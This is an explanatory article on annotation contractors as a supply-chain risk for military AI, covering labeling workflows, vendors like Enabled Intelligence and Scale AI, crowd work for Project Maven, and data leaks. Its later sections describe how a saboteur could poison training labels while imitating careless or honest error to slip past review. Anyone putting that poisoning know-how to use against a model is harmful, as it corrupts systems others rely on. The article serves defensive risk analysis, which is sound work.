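# Data labeling and annotation contractors as a supply-chain risk for military AI

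## How labels are made and what they do in a military model

Data labeling, or annotation, means attaching answers to examples so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. Each answer is called a label, and the person who attaches it is an annotator. A label might be a box around a vehicle in a satellite photograph, along with the vehicle's type. Armed forces use models trained this way to find objects in imagery, sort text and answer questions. Much of the labeling goes to contractors, known as labeling vendors, who may pass it on to subcontractors or to a crowd of online workers.

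This arrangement carries a supply-chain risk, meaning that someone outside the buyer's direct control can tamper with a component before the buyer receives it. An annotator, or somebody with power over annotators, could deliberately mislabel data. This would be data poisoning, the deliberate changing of training data so that the trained model misbehaves. NSA, CISA and partners (2025), a group of security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, name the data supply chain and poisoned data as two of three significant risk areas for the data behind AI systems.

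Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI into military work, has generated millions of labels, according to *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). The NGA analyzes imagery for the US military and intelligence services and took over Maven's imagery side in 2023. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, described labeling as key to a model's ability to separate friend from foe.

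### From satellite image to labeled example

*xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes one large labeling job from start to finish. Most of the researchers worked for NGA or for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. xView is public research data, not the training set of a fielded system, and classified projects may differ in the details.

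The team first chose 60 object classes and grouped most of them under seven parent classes, placing "excavator", for instance, under "engineering vehicle". They took the coordinates of mines, ports, airfields and similar places from open databases, checked by hand that the satellite images contained the wanted objects, and cut the images into chips of one square kilometer, with pixels 30 centimeters across. These choices already limit the finished model. For example, a detector trained on the dataset cannot report a vehicle type outside the 60 classes, because the dataset has no label for it.

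Annotators at a single facility then labeled the chips using a written guide to the classes and rules. They had seen correct and incorrect examples of every class in training sessions, and they could message the dataset team with questions, such as how a facility differs from a building. Each annotator took one general category and drew a tight box around every instance of it. Annotators who could not tell the exact type used the parent class. Both rules matter for security. Because each annotator takes a whole category, one person decides, subject to review, what every truck in a square kilometer is. The parent-class rule also lets someone label every cargo truck as "truck", which is less useful but doesn't clearly break a rule.

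Some projects need the shape of an object as well as its position. Annotators for *iSAID* (2019), a dataset of aerial images with 15 object categories, trained for about four hours and then traced the outline of each object. Their work then went through a five-stage quality check.

xView's own review had three stages. Annotators took turns checking one another's boxes. Supervisors looked for duplicates, invalid class names and chips that someone had left unfinished. Finally, experts, among them professional imagery analysts, labeled six chips from each batch themselves and compared the results. A box counted as a match if its overlap with the expert's box came to at least half of the area that the two covered together. To pass, a batch needed a recall of 0.95, meaning that annotators had found 95 percent of the experts' objects, and a precision of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the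 annotators' boxes matched an expert's box. A batch could therefore pass with one box in four matching nothing the experts had drawn. There were four batches, which puts the expert sample at 24 square kilometers out of more than 1,400. Batches that failed went back for correction.

In xView, one annotator's answer became the label once it passed review. Other projects ask several people the same question and combine their answers. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabeled four widely used datasets of street scenes and everyday photographs this way in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Annotators first made three passes, placing a point on anything that might belong to a given class. Others drew a box at each point, and at least 11 people then named the object in each box. Their votes became a soft label, which is a set of probabilities over the classes. For example, if eight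 of eleven people answer "truck" and three answer "bus", the label is 73 percent truck and 27 percent bus. If a single answer is needed, it is the class with the most votes.

A single dishonest annotator has little influence in this kind of voting, because one vote in eleven moves the soft label by nine percentage points and seldom changes the winning class. The method still has two weaknesses. An object that nobody marks in the opening passes never reaches the voters. Voters also see the class that the earlier annotator proposed, and Penquitt and colleagues found that in some of the datasets people tended to accept it, a bias the researchers then corrected for statistically.

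### What training does with a label

The *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), the US Department of Defense's manual for testing AI-enabled systems during development, uses the common name "ground truth" for the labels in training data. The name is misleading, as the arithmetic of training shows.

Learning from labeled examples is supervised learning. The model receives an image and gives a probability for each class. A formula, the loss function, turns the gap between those probabilities and the label into a number, and the training program adjusts the model's internal parameters slightly to make the number smaller. It repeats this over the whole dataset many times. For class names the usual loss function is cross-entropy:

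L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here N is the number of examples, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is the label supplied with it, θ are the model's parameters, and p is the probability the model gives to that label. For a detector, the formula has another term, which compares the position of the predicted box with that of the box the annotator drew.

Suppose an image shows a fuel truck and the label reads "missile launcher". If the model gives "missile launcher" a probability of 0.9, this example adds about 0.11 to the sum. If the model gives it only 0.1, because it has correctly put most of the probability on "fuel truck", the example adds 2.30. Because the formula uses the label and not the vehicle's true identity, training pushes the parameters toward the wrong answer.

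A sufficiently flexible model reaches the lowest loss when its probabilities match how often annotators used each label for a given kind of image. If annotators labeled three in ten similar-looking launchers "truck", the best-scoring output for such a launcher is 30 percent truck. The practical damage depends on how many labels are wrong and which examples have them.

### Labels in tests and in ratings

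Developers also use labels to test a model, by holding part of the labeled data out of training and scoring the model on it. Lam and colleagues put about 59 percent of xView's objects into the training set and split the rest almost evenly between a validation set and a test set. All of those labels came from the same annotators and the same guide. If the annotators had consistently mislabeled one kind of aircraft, a model that copied the mistake would have scored higher than one that identified the aircraft correctly.

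Ordinary labeling errors can distort a detector's test score. When Penquitt and colleagues relabeled the validation images of COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the number of labeled objects rose by 40 percent. It rose by 60 percent on the street scenes of KITTI, partly because the original annotators had followed a rule to leave some regions unlabeled. When a detector finds an unlabeled object, the test normally counts it as a false alarm. With the new labels, the models' scores changed but their ranking stayed largely the same. A test with faulty labels may therefore still show which of two detectors is better but mislead about how good either one is.

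A bad score for one class does not show that its labels are bad, either. In the first experiments on xView, detectors scored below 1 percent average precision (a standard measure of detection quality) on "pickup truck" and "hut/tent", although each class had over a thousand examples. Those detectors date from 2018, but small objects that resemble their neighbors are hard for any model to detect, so a tester who sees one class fail has several possible explanations besides bad labels.

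DoD's guidebook calls for testers to check whether data are correctly labeled and free from poisoning when they verify a dataset. Developers should also supply a data card, a short description of the dataset's source, purpose, labels and any known risks. The recommended contents do not include who attached the labels or how often annotators agreed.

Operational testing, for which DoD (2024) set procedures in Manual 5000.101, can partly avoid the problem because testers who park a known vehicle in front of the sensor do not need an annotator to identify it. However, they can stage only a limited number of scenes. NGA has started a pilot to accredit computer-vision models. Whitworth said it should hold everyone to the same standards on distinction, accuracy, precision and errors of location, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. Scoring accuracy and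 precision requires reference answers, so accreditation would still depend on labels.

Labels for language models are often ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater typically reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A separate model learns to predict these choices, by much the same method as the detector learns class names, and developers then adjust the language model toward answers that the separate model scores highly. NSA, CISA and partners recommend that organizations digitally sign this feedback data, among other datasets. Choosing the better of two summaries of an intelligence report is even more a matter of opinion than identifying a vehicle type. In early 2025, DoD described the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy.

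### Authorization and the control catalog

Before a unit can use the finished detector, the system that runs it needs cybersecurity approval under the Risk Management Framework (RMF). In *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) traces the RMF to a federal information security law that requires agencies to follow standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the RMF, an organization rates how much harm a breach of the system would do, selects security requirements to match, puts them in place, has them assessed, obtains an official's approval and then monitors the system. DoD (2022) made this process its policy in Instruction 8510.01.

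In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), as DoD now also calls itself, announced a replacement for the RMF, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It presented the construct as a move from static checklists to continuous, automated monitoring, in five phases from design to operations. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the release consisted of a two-page outline and a graphic, and a government shutdown delayed the implementation plan. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), dated that November, still listed Instruction 8510.01. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reported that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, was still describing the overhaul as under way in 2026. Carroll treated the RMF as the governing framework in August 2026.

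The approval is called an authorization to operate (ATO). In granting it, a designated authorizing official accepts the remaining risk. An ATO covers the people, processes and technology of one system for one mission, so the same software generally needs a separate authorization for a different mission. For AI, DoD's guide to tailoring its cybersecurity rules (DoD, 2025) treats the model separately from the computers that host it. The host servers or cloud service need an ATO. The model, which DoD defines as an algorithm and a data set, goes through a lighter procedure called Assess Only, and the resulting evidence goes into the ATO file. Authorizing officials should consider the model's performance figures in their decision, but they are not responsible for its performance. A system can therefore have a valid ATO even if its model was trained on wrong labels. Finding those labels is mostly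 the job of developers and testers.

The security requirements come from a NIST catalog, Special Publication 800-53. Its numbered requirements, called controls, are grouped into families such as access control (AC) and supply chain risk management (SR), which includes supplier assessments (SR-6). CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems, sets out which of these controls a system needs, based on how much it depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Since October 2023 DoD has required its organizations to use this selection for all their systems, including those that are not national security systems. Programs may depart from it if they record the departure in the system's security plan. In its tailoring guide, DoD extends the reasoning behind the acquisition and supply-chain controls to data, and recommends documenting where the data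 came from and how reliable they are.

### An intact label and a correct label

Technical protections for data rely heavily on hashes and signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A digital signature ties the file to whoever holds a particular secret key. NSA, CISA and partners recommend using both, keeping a log of changes that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and having each person who revises a dataset sign the revision.

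These measures stop real attacks. Some large public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy addresses that have expired and put different content there. The agencies say this can cost as little as $60 for one dataset. If the dataset's publisher recorded a hash of every original file, users can detect the swap when they download the files.

Hashes and signatures cannot detect a false label that the annotator entered, because the error is already in the file when the vendor hashes and signs it. Every later check succeeds, since the signature shows only who supplied the label and the hash shows only that it has not changed after signing. Content credentials, a form of signed metadata that records the origin and editing of a media file, have a similar limit. NSA, CISA and partners concede that a consumer cannot tell from the metadata alone whether the content is true.

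Software has this weakness too, since a supplier can sign a malicious program. But a program has a specification, and engineers can read its source code, rebuild it and compare the result with what the supplier delivered. A label is a judgment about an image under the rules of a labeling guide, so checking it means judging the image again.

Some labels can be checked against an independent record. *A2A-UAV* (2026) is a dataset of drones photographed from the air. Its annotators drew the boxes by hand, but the drone's name on each box came from the flight log for that recording session, so anyone with the log can check it. A satellite image of a foreign airfield has no such log, so a reviewer who doubts a label has to rely on a second annotator, an experienced analyst or another sensor's view of the same place.

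## Who labels military data

Annotators for military projects fall roughly into four groups: staff with security clearances who work in secure rooms, domestic staff without clearances, teams at managed centers abroad, and open crowds of online workers. A clearance is permission to see secret information, which a government grants after investigating the person. The groups differ in what they can see and how well the vendor knows them. A vendor may use more than one group on the same contract.

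### What different annotators can see and change

Cleared staff see the most. *Geospatial AI Data Annotator*, a job advertisement from the labeling vendor Enabled Intelligence, requires US citizenship and eligibility for a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence that the government restricts even among people with that clearance. The annotators work in the company's office in Falls Church, Virginia, on material that ranges from unclassified to classified. Because applicants need only be eligible for the clearance, new employees may start on unclassified images while they wait for it. Annotators also help engineers design new features for the labeling tools. Someone in this job can probably work out what a model is for and which mistakes would hurt it most. But the company knows who its annotators are and, if it keeps proper records,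 who attached each label.

Scale AI, a San Francisco company that labeled Maven's data before Enabled Intelligence did, has a center in St. Louis with hundreds of annotators. It says that more than a hundred of its staff there have received security clearances, which suggests that many others worked without one. Most of the staff came from unrelated jobs (the company mentions baristas, artists and nurses) and learned the work from geospatial experts. They now also train language models to use military terminology.

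A posting for the same center, Scale AI's *Data Labeling Quality Specialist* (2024), offered $18 to $24 an hour. Applicants had to pass a background check and be able to obtain a Secret clearance, one level below Top Secret. The duties included labeling data, auditing finished work and writing error reports. An auditor decides which mistakes go back for correction, so a dishonest one can let other people's wrong labels through as well as add new ones.

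Even an ordinary annotator handles a lot of data. Scale AI's *Scale STL*, a web page about the center, reports 100 million geospatial annotations for the Defense Department. It also reports that the center hired more than 200 Missourians with no AI experience and over 50 geospatial analysts. If 250 people had shared the work equally, each would have produced about 400,000 annotations, or 0.4 percent of the total. Actual shares will have varied with turnover and how much software helped. Someone who labeled 0.4 percent of the dataset could have labeled a much larger share of a rare class, especially if the vendor assigned annotators by category, as the xView team did.

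At a managed center abroad, a vendor or its subcontractor supervises annotators in a lower-wage country. These workers would not normally see classified data, since the United States generally reserves clearances for its citizens, but they could see commercial satellite images, photographs of vehicles or recordings of speech. A local supervisor knows them, but the military buyer may not even know which company employs them, because the buyer's contract is with another firm higher in the supply chain. Appen's Somali transcription work, described below, was similar, although the workers were freelancers.

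In an open crowd, people sign up on a website and take small tasks from it. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) call them micro-workers, who carry out fragments of large data projects from their own computers or phones. A crowd worker typically sees one image, recording or piece of text at a time, with brief instructions and no customer's name, which makes it hard to aim false labels at a particular military model. But joining is easy, and the platform may know little about who is behind an account. Having several workers vote on each label stops helping if one person controls several of the voting accounts.

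Other people in the labeling chain have more influence over the labels than any annotator. Whoever writes the labeling guide can change a whole class, for instance by telling annotators to mark every truck with a canvas cover as civilian. Honest annotators would then agree on the wrong labels. Project managers choose who labels which images, and engineers can alter files after labeling. A clearance requirement that covers only annotators would miss these people.

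### The Sequoia contract

NGA's Sequoia contract is the largest US government labeling project made public so far. NGA (2024) asked for bids in September 2024, offering a single winner up to $708 million over up to seven years. Sequoia is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, so NGA orders work as needed and has not promised to spend the full $708 million.

Sequoia's main named user is NGA's Maven program, whose computer-vision models detect, track and classify objects and look for patterns. Sequoia also covers labels for language processing, analytic models and automating office work, and it can serve other programs in NGA, the wider geospatial intelligence community and the Defense Department. NGA put the full request for proposals on a classified website, so outsiders cannot read what NGA requires of annotators, how it checks their work or which subcontractors it permits.

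Enabled Intelligence won the contract on September 25, 2025, at a firm fixed price with a ceiling of $708.3 million, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. The ordering period has a three-year base and one four-year option, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*. NGA can therefore leave after three years without canceling. A government shutdown delayed the news until November, when Bloomberg's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reported that the company had beaten Scale AI.

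Scale AI had held a one-year, $24 million bridge contract for Maven labels since July 2024. If NGA spent the whole Sequoia ceiling evenly over seven years, that would be about $101 million a year, roughly four times as much, though on a wider range of programs. Scale AI told the *Observer* that it was proud of its four years on the program and that its government business was growing regardless of any single award. That business did grow in May 2026, when the Pentagon gave the company, in which Meta holds a stake, a $500 million contract to help sift data and support decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

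Because one company holds Sequoia, NGA has one prime contractor to inspect and one set of records to search when a label looks wrong. But a dishonest supervisor or a bad labeling guide at that company could affect several programs at once, and NGA would have no labels from a second vendor under the same contract for comparison.

Enabled Intelligence opened in 2020 and specializes in labeling sensitive and classified data. The Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI* gives the fullest description of its workforce. The company had more than 130 employees in late 2025, 60 percent of them neurodivergent, a term that includes autistic people. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, attributed much of its success to their concentration and skill with patterns. The company did all its labeling in-house and sent none abroad. Under Sequoia, its staff label aircraft and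 other military equipment, as well as coastline changes and wildfire damage.

Many of these employees were new. Kant said the company doubled its staff in the last week of October 2025 and again by early November. Melwood (2025), a nonprofit that trains people with disabilities and supplies many of the recruits, expected the contract to create up to 100 jobs. If the 130 employees already included the new hires, which Melwood's estimate makes likely, about three quarters of the staff had been there only a few weeks. Some already had training, because Melwood's boot camps teach people to label train tracks, vehicles and aircraft in satellite images, and some graduates go on to paid internships at the company. By October 2026 the Virginia team had reached 150 and the headquarters had more secure space, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square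 Feet* (2026).

The company advertises an accuracy of about 95 percent. Melwood and Newsroom America both repeat the figure without explaining how it was measured. It could mean the share of objects that annotators found, the share they classified correctly, or the share of a sample that passed review, and these can differ a good deal. If it means the share of correct labels, a million labels would contain about 50,000 wrong ones.

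Enabled Intelligence can share some of the work under Sequoia with other companies. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* names BAE Systems, Vantor and Whiteboard Federal as partners, along with unnamed "others", but does not describe their tasks. Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, also sells NGA access to commercial satellite imagery, so it may help supply both images and labels. Subcontractors like these, and any subcontractors of their own, are lower-tier suppliers. Because NGA's direct contract is with Enabled Intelligence, the agency depends on that company for much of what it knows about the lower-tier suppliers.

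Another subcontractor, the AI company Seekr, joined in August 2026. It will build software agents to speed up labeling and quality checks, according to Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence partners with Seekr on NGA, other IC contracts*. Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, reports that Seekr will work across Enabled Intelligence's national security contracts, including programs run by NGA. These presumably include Sequoia, although neither article names it when describing Seekr's role. The two companies promise lower costs with no loss of accuracy. The arrangement gives one lower-tier supplier influence over both the labels and the checks on them, even if its employees never label any images.

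Responsibility for the software that commanders use is also moving. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered NGA to transfer administration and oversight of the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's research and engineering office would also replace NGA as the system's authorizing official. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told DefenseScoop that in theory nothing would change for NGA's own Maven program, but that this needed checking. If Manson's reading is right, NGA will keep buying labels while another office accepts the platform's security risk, so anyone at NGA who finds a bad batch of labels would have to warn a different organization.

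### Crowd work for Project Maven

Maven's early labeling was much less controlled. In 2017 Google agreed to build software to help Air Force analysts sort through thousands of hours of drone video. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails showing that in October 2017 Google sent raw images and labeling instructions to CrowdFlower, a crowd-work company later renamed Figure Eight. Google's engineers improved the instructions over the following month, and the labels helped its software distinguish buildings, trees and other objects.

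The images were wide-area motion imagery, which repeatedly captures a large area, often a whole town, so that an analyst can follow vehicles and people through it. The Intercept called them satellite images, although this kind of imagery usually comes from aircraft. It did not identify the places shown. According to leaked documents, the Pentagon wanted users to be able to select any building and bring up the people and vehicles connected with it.

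Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed in a 2018 interview that the company had taken part in Maven. Pleskow said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and that most customers chose to stay anonymous. Former workers said they were usually told the reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognize a product, but not which company would get the data. When The Intercept asked whether crowd workers were still labeling for Maven, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not reply.

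The Intercept established that images for Maven, a military targeting project, went to workers on Figure Eight's platform whom the Pentagon had not hired and who did not know whom they were working for. The platform as a whole had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, as well as in the United States. This detail most worries people who think about sabotage, but The Intercept did not show that anyone in Russia labeled Maven images, and it reported no deliberate mislabeling.

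Keeping the customer's name secret gives some protection, since workers who do not know that a task is military have less reason to sabotage it. The protection is weak when the images reveal the purpose, as overhead pictures of a town in a war zone might. Secrecy also takes away workers' choice about whether to do military work. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially when the work is morally or politically controversial. Telling them would let objectors leave, but it would also let hostile workers know which tasks to sabotage. A buyer can avoid this conflict by not using an anonymous crowd for military data.

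A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowd platform, also reported contributing to military intelligence without knowing it, in a February 2026 article in Tech Policy Press. The worker signed up in 2015, while recovering from health problems, and did tasks such as transcribing conversations and categorizing videos. This is one person's account, which is weaker evidence than the emails and the company's confirmation in the Maven case.

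### Appen's language data

Appen, an Australian company founded in 1996, sells speech and text data for training language software and says it has a million workers. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that US military agencies awarded Appen contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. Most of the money came from the Air Force or the Army's contracting arm.

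Three subcontracts from 2015 to 2017, together worth $287,500, supplied language data for a project called "tactical language interpreter". One mentions the Rivet Joint, an aircraft that intercepts communications and radar signals. The reporters valued the Rivet Joint work, done for an Air Force unit that modifies surveillance planes, at $145,000. They could not establish whether the data went into software on the aircraft or was used for tests or crew training. Most of the military units that received freedom of information requests did not answer or said they had no relevant records. One unit sent 720 pages, all completely blacked out.

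Two other contracts involved the Somali language. One was for a database of transcribed telephone conversations used to build speech recognition, and the other was for an Air Force research project on speech and audio for military applications. The reporters saw no evidence that either was connected with the Rivet Joint. Former managers said sanctions made it too difficult to hire and pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya.

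One of those speakers, whom the report calls Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and was living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in north-west Kenya. Between 2015 and 2018, Ismail transcribed short recordings, some from news reports or public meetings, including the interruptions and background noise. Inaccurate work came back for correction. The platform hid even the project manager's name, and Ismail and friends used to ask one another what the work was for. A worker on other Somali projects said Appen gave instructions for the tasks but never explained where the data was going.

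The evidence does not fully support the headline. The contracts show that Appen sold Somali data to the US military, and the interviews show that refugees and others transcribed Somali for Appen. The reporters acknowledged that they could not connect Ismail's recordings to a military contract. Appen did not respond to their requests for comment. Nine former managers said that the company closely guarded the details of its defense work, and one who ran Somali teams was often not told how clients would use the data.

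Somali transcripts are hard for a buyer to check. This manager recalled that the team had to standardize the spelling and could find only one dictionary, from Italian to Somali. When so few people can read a language, the reviewers are likely to come from the same small community as the transcribers. US forces have been fighting in Somalia since at least 2007, so some transcribers might have had strong feelings about the customer if they had known who it was. None of this is evidence that anyone falsified a transcript, but an English-speaking program office would have had little chance of noticing if someone had.

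There is much less public information about other countries' armed forces. Britain owns three Rivet Joints and works closely with the United States on their missions, but its Ministry of Defence declined to comment on the Appen contracts. In Russia, the best-documented case is domestic surveillance. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*, from a network of investigative journalists, describes how workers in East Africa and South Asia labeled images and drew boxes around people in security-camera footage. Without knowing it, they helped to train facial recognition that Russia used to suppress dissent. American contracts are therefore not the only ones that hide the customer from workers, although this case is little evidence of how Russia's military labels its own data.

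### What a labeling vendor can leak

A vendor that handles military data can expose it as well as corrupt it. The labeling guide alone shows what the buyer wants to find, because it lists the classes to label. If the guide separates two versions of a missile launcher, the buyer probably believes its sensors can tell them apart. If the guide has no class for decoys, an adversary might guess that decoys will work.

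The images reveal more, because their sharpness shows how small an object the sensor can make out, and their angles and times can suggest how the sensor moves and how often it returns. A large enough collection also shows which places and weather conditions it covers well and which it lacks. Lists of corrected labels would be especially useful to an attacker, since they show which objects annotators and models confuse. The attacker could use them to hide equipment, or to choose false labels that reviewers would take for ordinary mistakes.

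Such conclusions can be wrong, because a place missing from one vendor's files may appear in another vendor's or in a classified collection. This uncertainty is smaller when one company does most of the labeling, so a leak from a vendor with a contract like Sequoia would be more useful than a leak from one of many small vendors. Changing vendors does not remove the risk, because the previous vendor's staff still remember the classes and their problems.

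Labeling and training-data companies had several security failures in 2025 and 2026. The largest was at Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that a hacking group had hidden malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The code collected login credentials from companies that installed it. Developers removed it within hours of its discovery. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

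Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the breach and outside investigators were working on it, but did not answer specific questions about the hackers' claims. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and a class action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people followed, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

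Nolan's report mentions no military customer or data. The OECD incident database entry *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) refers to national security risks, but that phrase comes from an AI-generated summary that identifies no military files. The case is still relevant to military buyers because the attackers got in through software the vendor had installed, without needing to bribe or deceive an annotator. Labeling on an isolated classified network should block this route for stealing data, but unclassified military labeling may run on ordinary internet-connected computers.

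People can also take information with them when they change jobs. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reported that Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor. The complaint concerned business strategies, including plans for a large customer, not military labels.

In June 2025, *Business Insider* found that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the exposed material ran to thousands of pages in 85 documents and included training data and at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. The article named only technology companies as clients and reported no exposed military data. Scale AI could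 still have had similar habits in its government work, although it could not lawfully have put classified material in public Google Docs.

Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. If those files included labeling instructions, an outsider could have changed a rule that Scale AI's annotators would then have followed. Nobody has reported that this happened.

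## Honest error, careless work and sabotage

An annotator can mislabel data by honest mistake, through carelessness, or on purpose. US guidance classes all three as insider threats. *Insider Threats 101* (2024), a fact sheet from CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, defines an insider threat as the potential for someone to use authorized access, or special understanding of an organization, to harm it through "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts". CISA's fuller guide, updated in September 2026 with material on AI, covers the same range, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). An official warning about insiders at a labeling vendor may therefore be about tired annotators as well as hostile ones.

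The causes of bad labels need different remedies. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview from the University of Nebraska at Omaha, suggests better training or procedures for honest mistakes and better worker engagement for negligence. Neither would do much to stop someone who mislabels data on purpose.

### What separates the three

A label is wrong if it differs from the answer the buyer would want for that item, given what the model is for. A wrong label is an honest error if the person responsible was trying to get it right, careless work if they did not much care whether it was right, and sabotage if they wanted it to be wrong. Careless work usually happens because pay depends on speed or volume. It includes cheating, such as pasting in a chatbot's answer, because a cheat wants the money and not a faulty model.

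Honest errors cluster on hard items, such as vehicles that are small, shaded or half hidden, and different annotators tend to get the same ones wrong. Careless annotators take the quickest option, so they might pick the first class in the menu, draw a box too loosely or accept the software's suggestion. Their errors depend more on the labeling tool than on the image. Saboteurs choose errors that serve their aim, and they can copy either of the other patterns.

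Suppose a careless annotator labels 1,000 vehicles, of which 850 are trucks, 100 are missile launchers and 50 are buses. For one vehicle in five, the annotator picks "truck", the first choice in the menu, without looking. The rest are labeled correctly. On average, 170 of the 200 vehicles labeled without looking are trucks, 20 are launchers and 10 are buses. The annotator's overall accuracy is therefore 97 percent, even though a fifth of the launchers are labeled as trucks.

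A saboteur who wants the model to miss launchers could relabel the same 20, leave the buses alone and score 98 percent. This annotator's totals would differ from the careless one's only in the buses, and the saboteur can remove that difference by mislabeling ten buses too.

Imitating honest error takes more patience, because the saboteur can mislabel only launchers that are blurred or partly covered. An honest colleague might have made any one of these mistakes, so only the error rate is unusual. If colleagues miss three blurred launchers in ten and this annotator misses six, the explanation could be sabotage, poor training or bad eyesight. An investigator would need evidence beyond the labels to establish intent, such as messages, payments or a confession.

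### Four hard cases

An unclear labeling guide can lead every annotator to make the same mistake. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a task to label real clothing that a person might wear. Doll's clothes clearly don't count, but it is less clear whether clothes reflected in a mirror, a suit of armor or swimming fins do. A military equivalent would be a pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back, under a guide that offers only "civilian vehicle" and "military vehicle". If the buyer wants "military" and every annotator picks "civilian", the errors are honest and the fault lies in the guide. But because the annotators agree with each other and the errors all fall on one militarily important type of vehicle, someone who saw only the labels might well suspect sabotage.

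A supervisor could produce the same labels deliberately by rewriting the guide so that armed pickups count as civilian. The supervisor would be a saboteur, but the annotators who followed the new rule would be making honest errors. If the supervisor changed the rule to meet a deadline, without asking the buyer, the change would be careless work. A revision history of the guide would show who made the change and when, but not why.

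A vendor manager who alters labels after review leaves different evidence. Suppose nine of eleven annotators called a vehicle a launcher, two called it a truck, and the vendor delivered the label "truck". Anyone with the eleven votes can recount them and find the change, but a buyer who receives only the final labels cannot. The manager may have wanted the model to fail, which is sabotage, or may have been faking agreement to get a late batch through inspection. Faking agreement would be fraud, which a court might treat severely, but here it belongs with careless work because the manager would have been just as happy with correct labels.

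An annotator who mislabels data to protest its military use is a saboteur, however good the reasons, because the protest works only if the labels are wrong. Refusing the work openly or quitting is not sabotage. An annotator who learns what the data is for, loses interest and starts clicking through the tasks is careless.

The objectors in the public record mostly left or protested openly. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, gives a fuller account of the Mechanical Turk case mentioned earlier. Kauffman had marked whales, nesting cranes and tortoises in overhead images for a client called GeoHIVE. Then a task asked for "border crossings", with examples that showed footpaths and lone tire tracks in a desert. Kauffman did a few, suspected that the data would help someone catch people, and gave up GeoHIVE work, but does not report submitting any false labels. At Google, employees who objected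 to Maven protested openly, and some resigned. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, told The Intercept that he knew of no discontent among the crowd workers after the project became public, but this is weak evidence because he was not well placed to hear from anonymous workers.

Kauffman proposes letting workers opt out of weapons and surveillance projects when they fill in their profiles. Platforms already filter tasks this way, for instance by whether a worker owns an iPhone. An opt-out would give objectors a harmless way to avoid these projects, and because workers don't see the filtering, the platform would not have to announce which tasks were military.

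### The argument that annotators are an insider threat

A buyer should plan for sabotage if the same annotator has access to the data, knows which mistakes would matter, has a motive to make them, and is unlikely to be caught.

Access is hard to dispute, since entering labels is the annotator's job. But an annotator often cannot choose what to label. If a vendor distributes work at random among 250 annotators, and the dataset contains 1,000 images of a rare launcher, each annotator can expect to see about four. If three people label each image and the majority wins, two conspirators need to draw the same image. The chance is 6/(250 × 249), or about one in 10,000, for any one image, and about one in ten that it happens even once across all 1,000. (How many wrong labels it takes to harm a model is a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

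Assigning work at random is a good defense against sabotage by ordinary annotators, provided the vendor does it. The xView team instead gave each annotator a whole category. Random assignment does not stop sabotage by auditors, supervisors and engineers, who can change labels that other people made.

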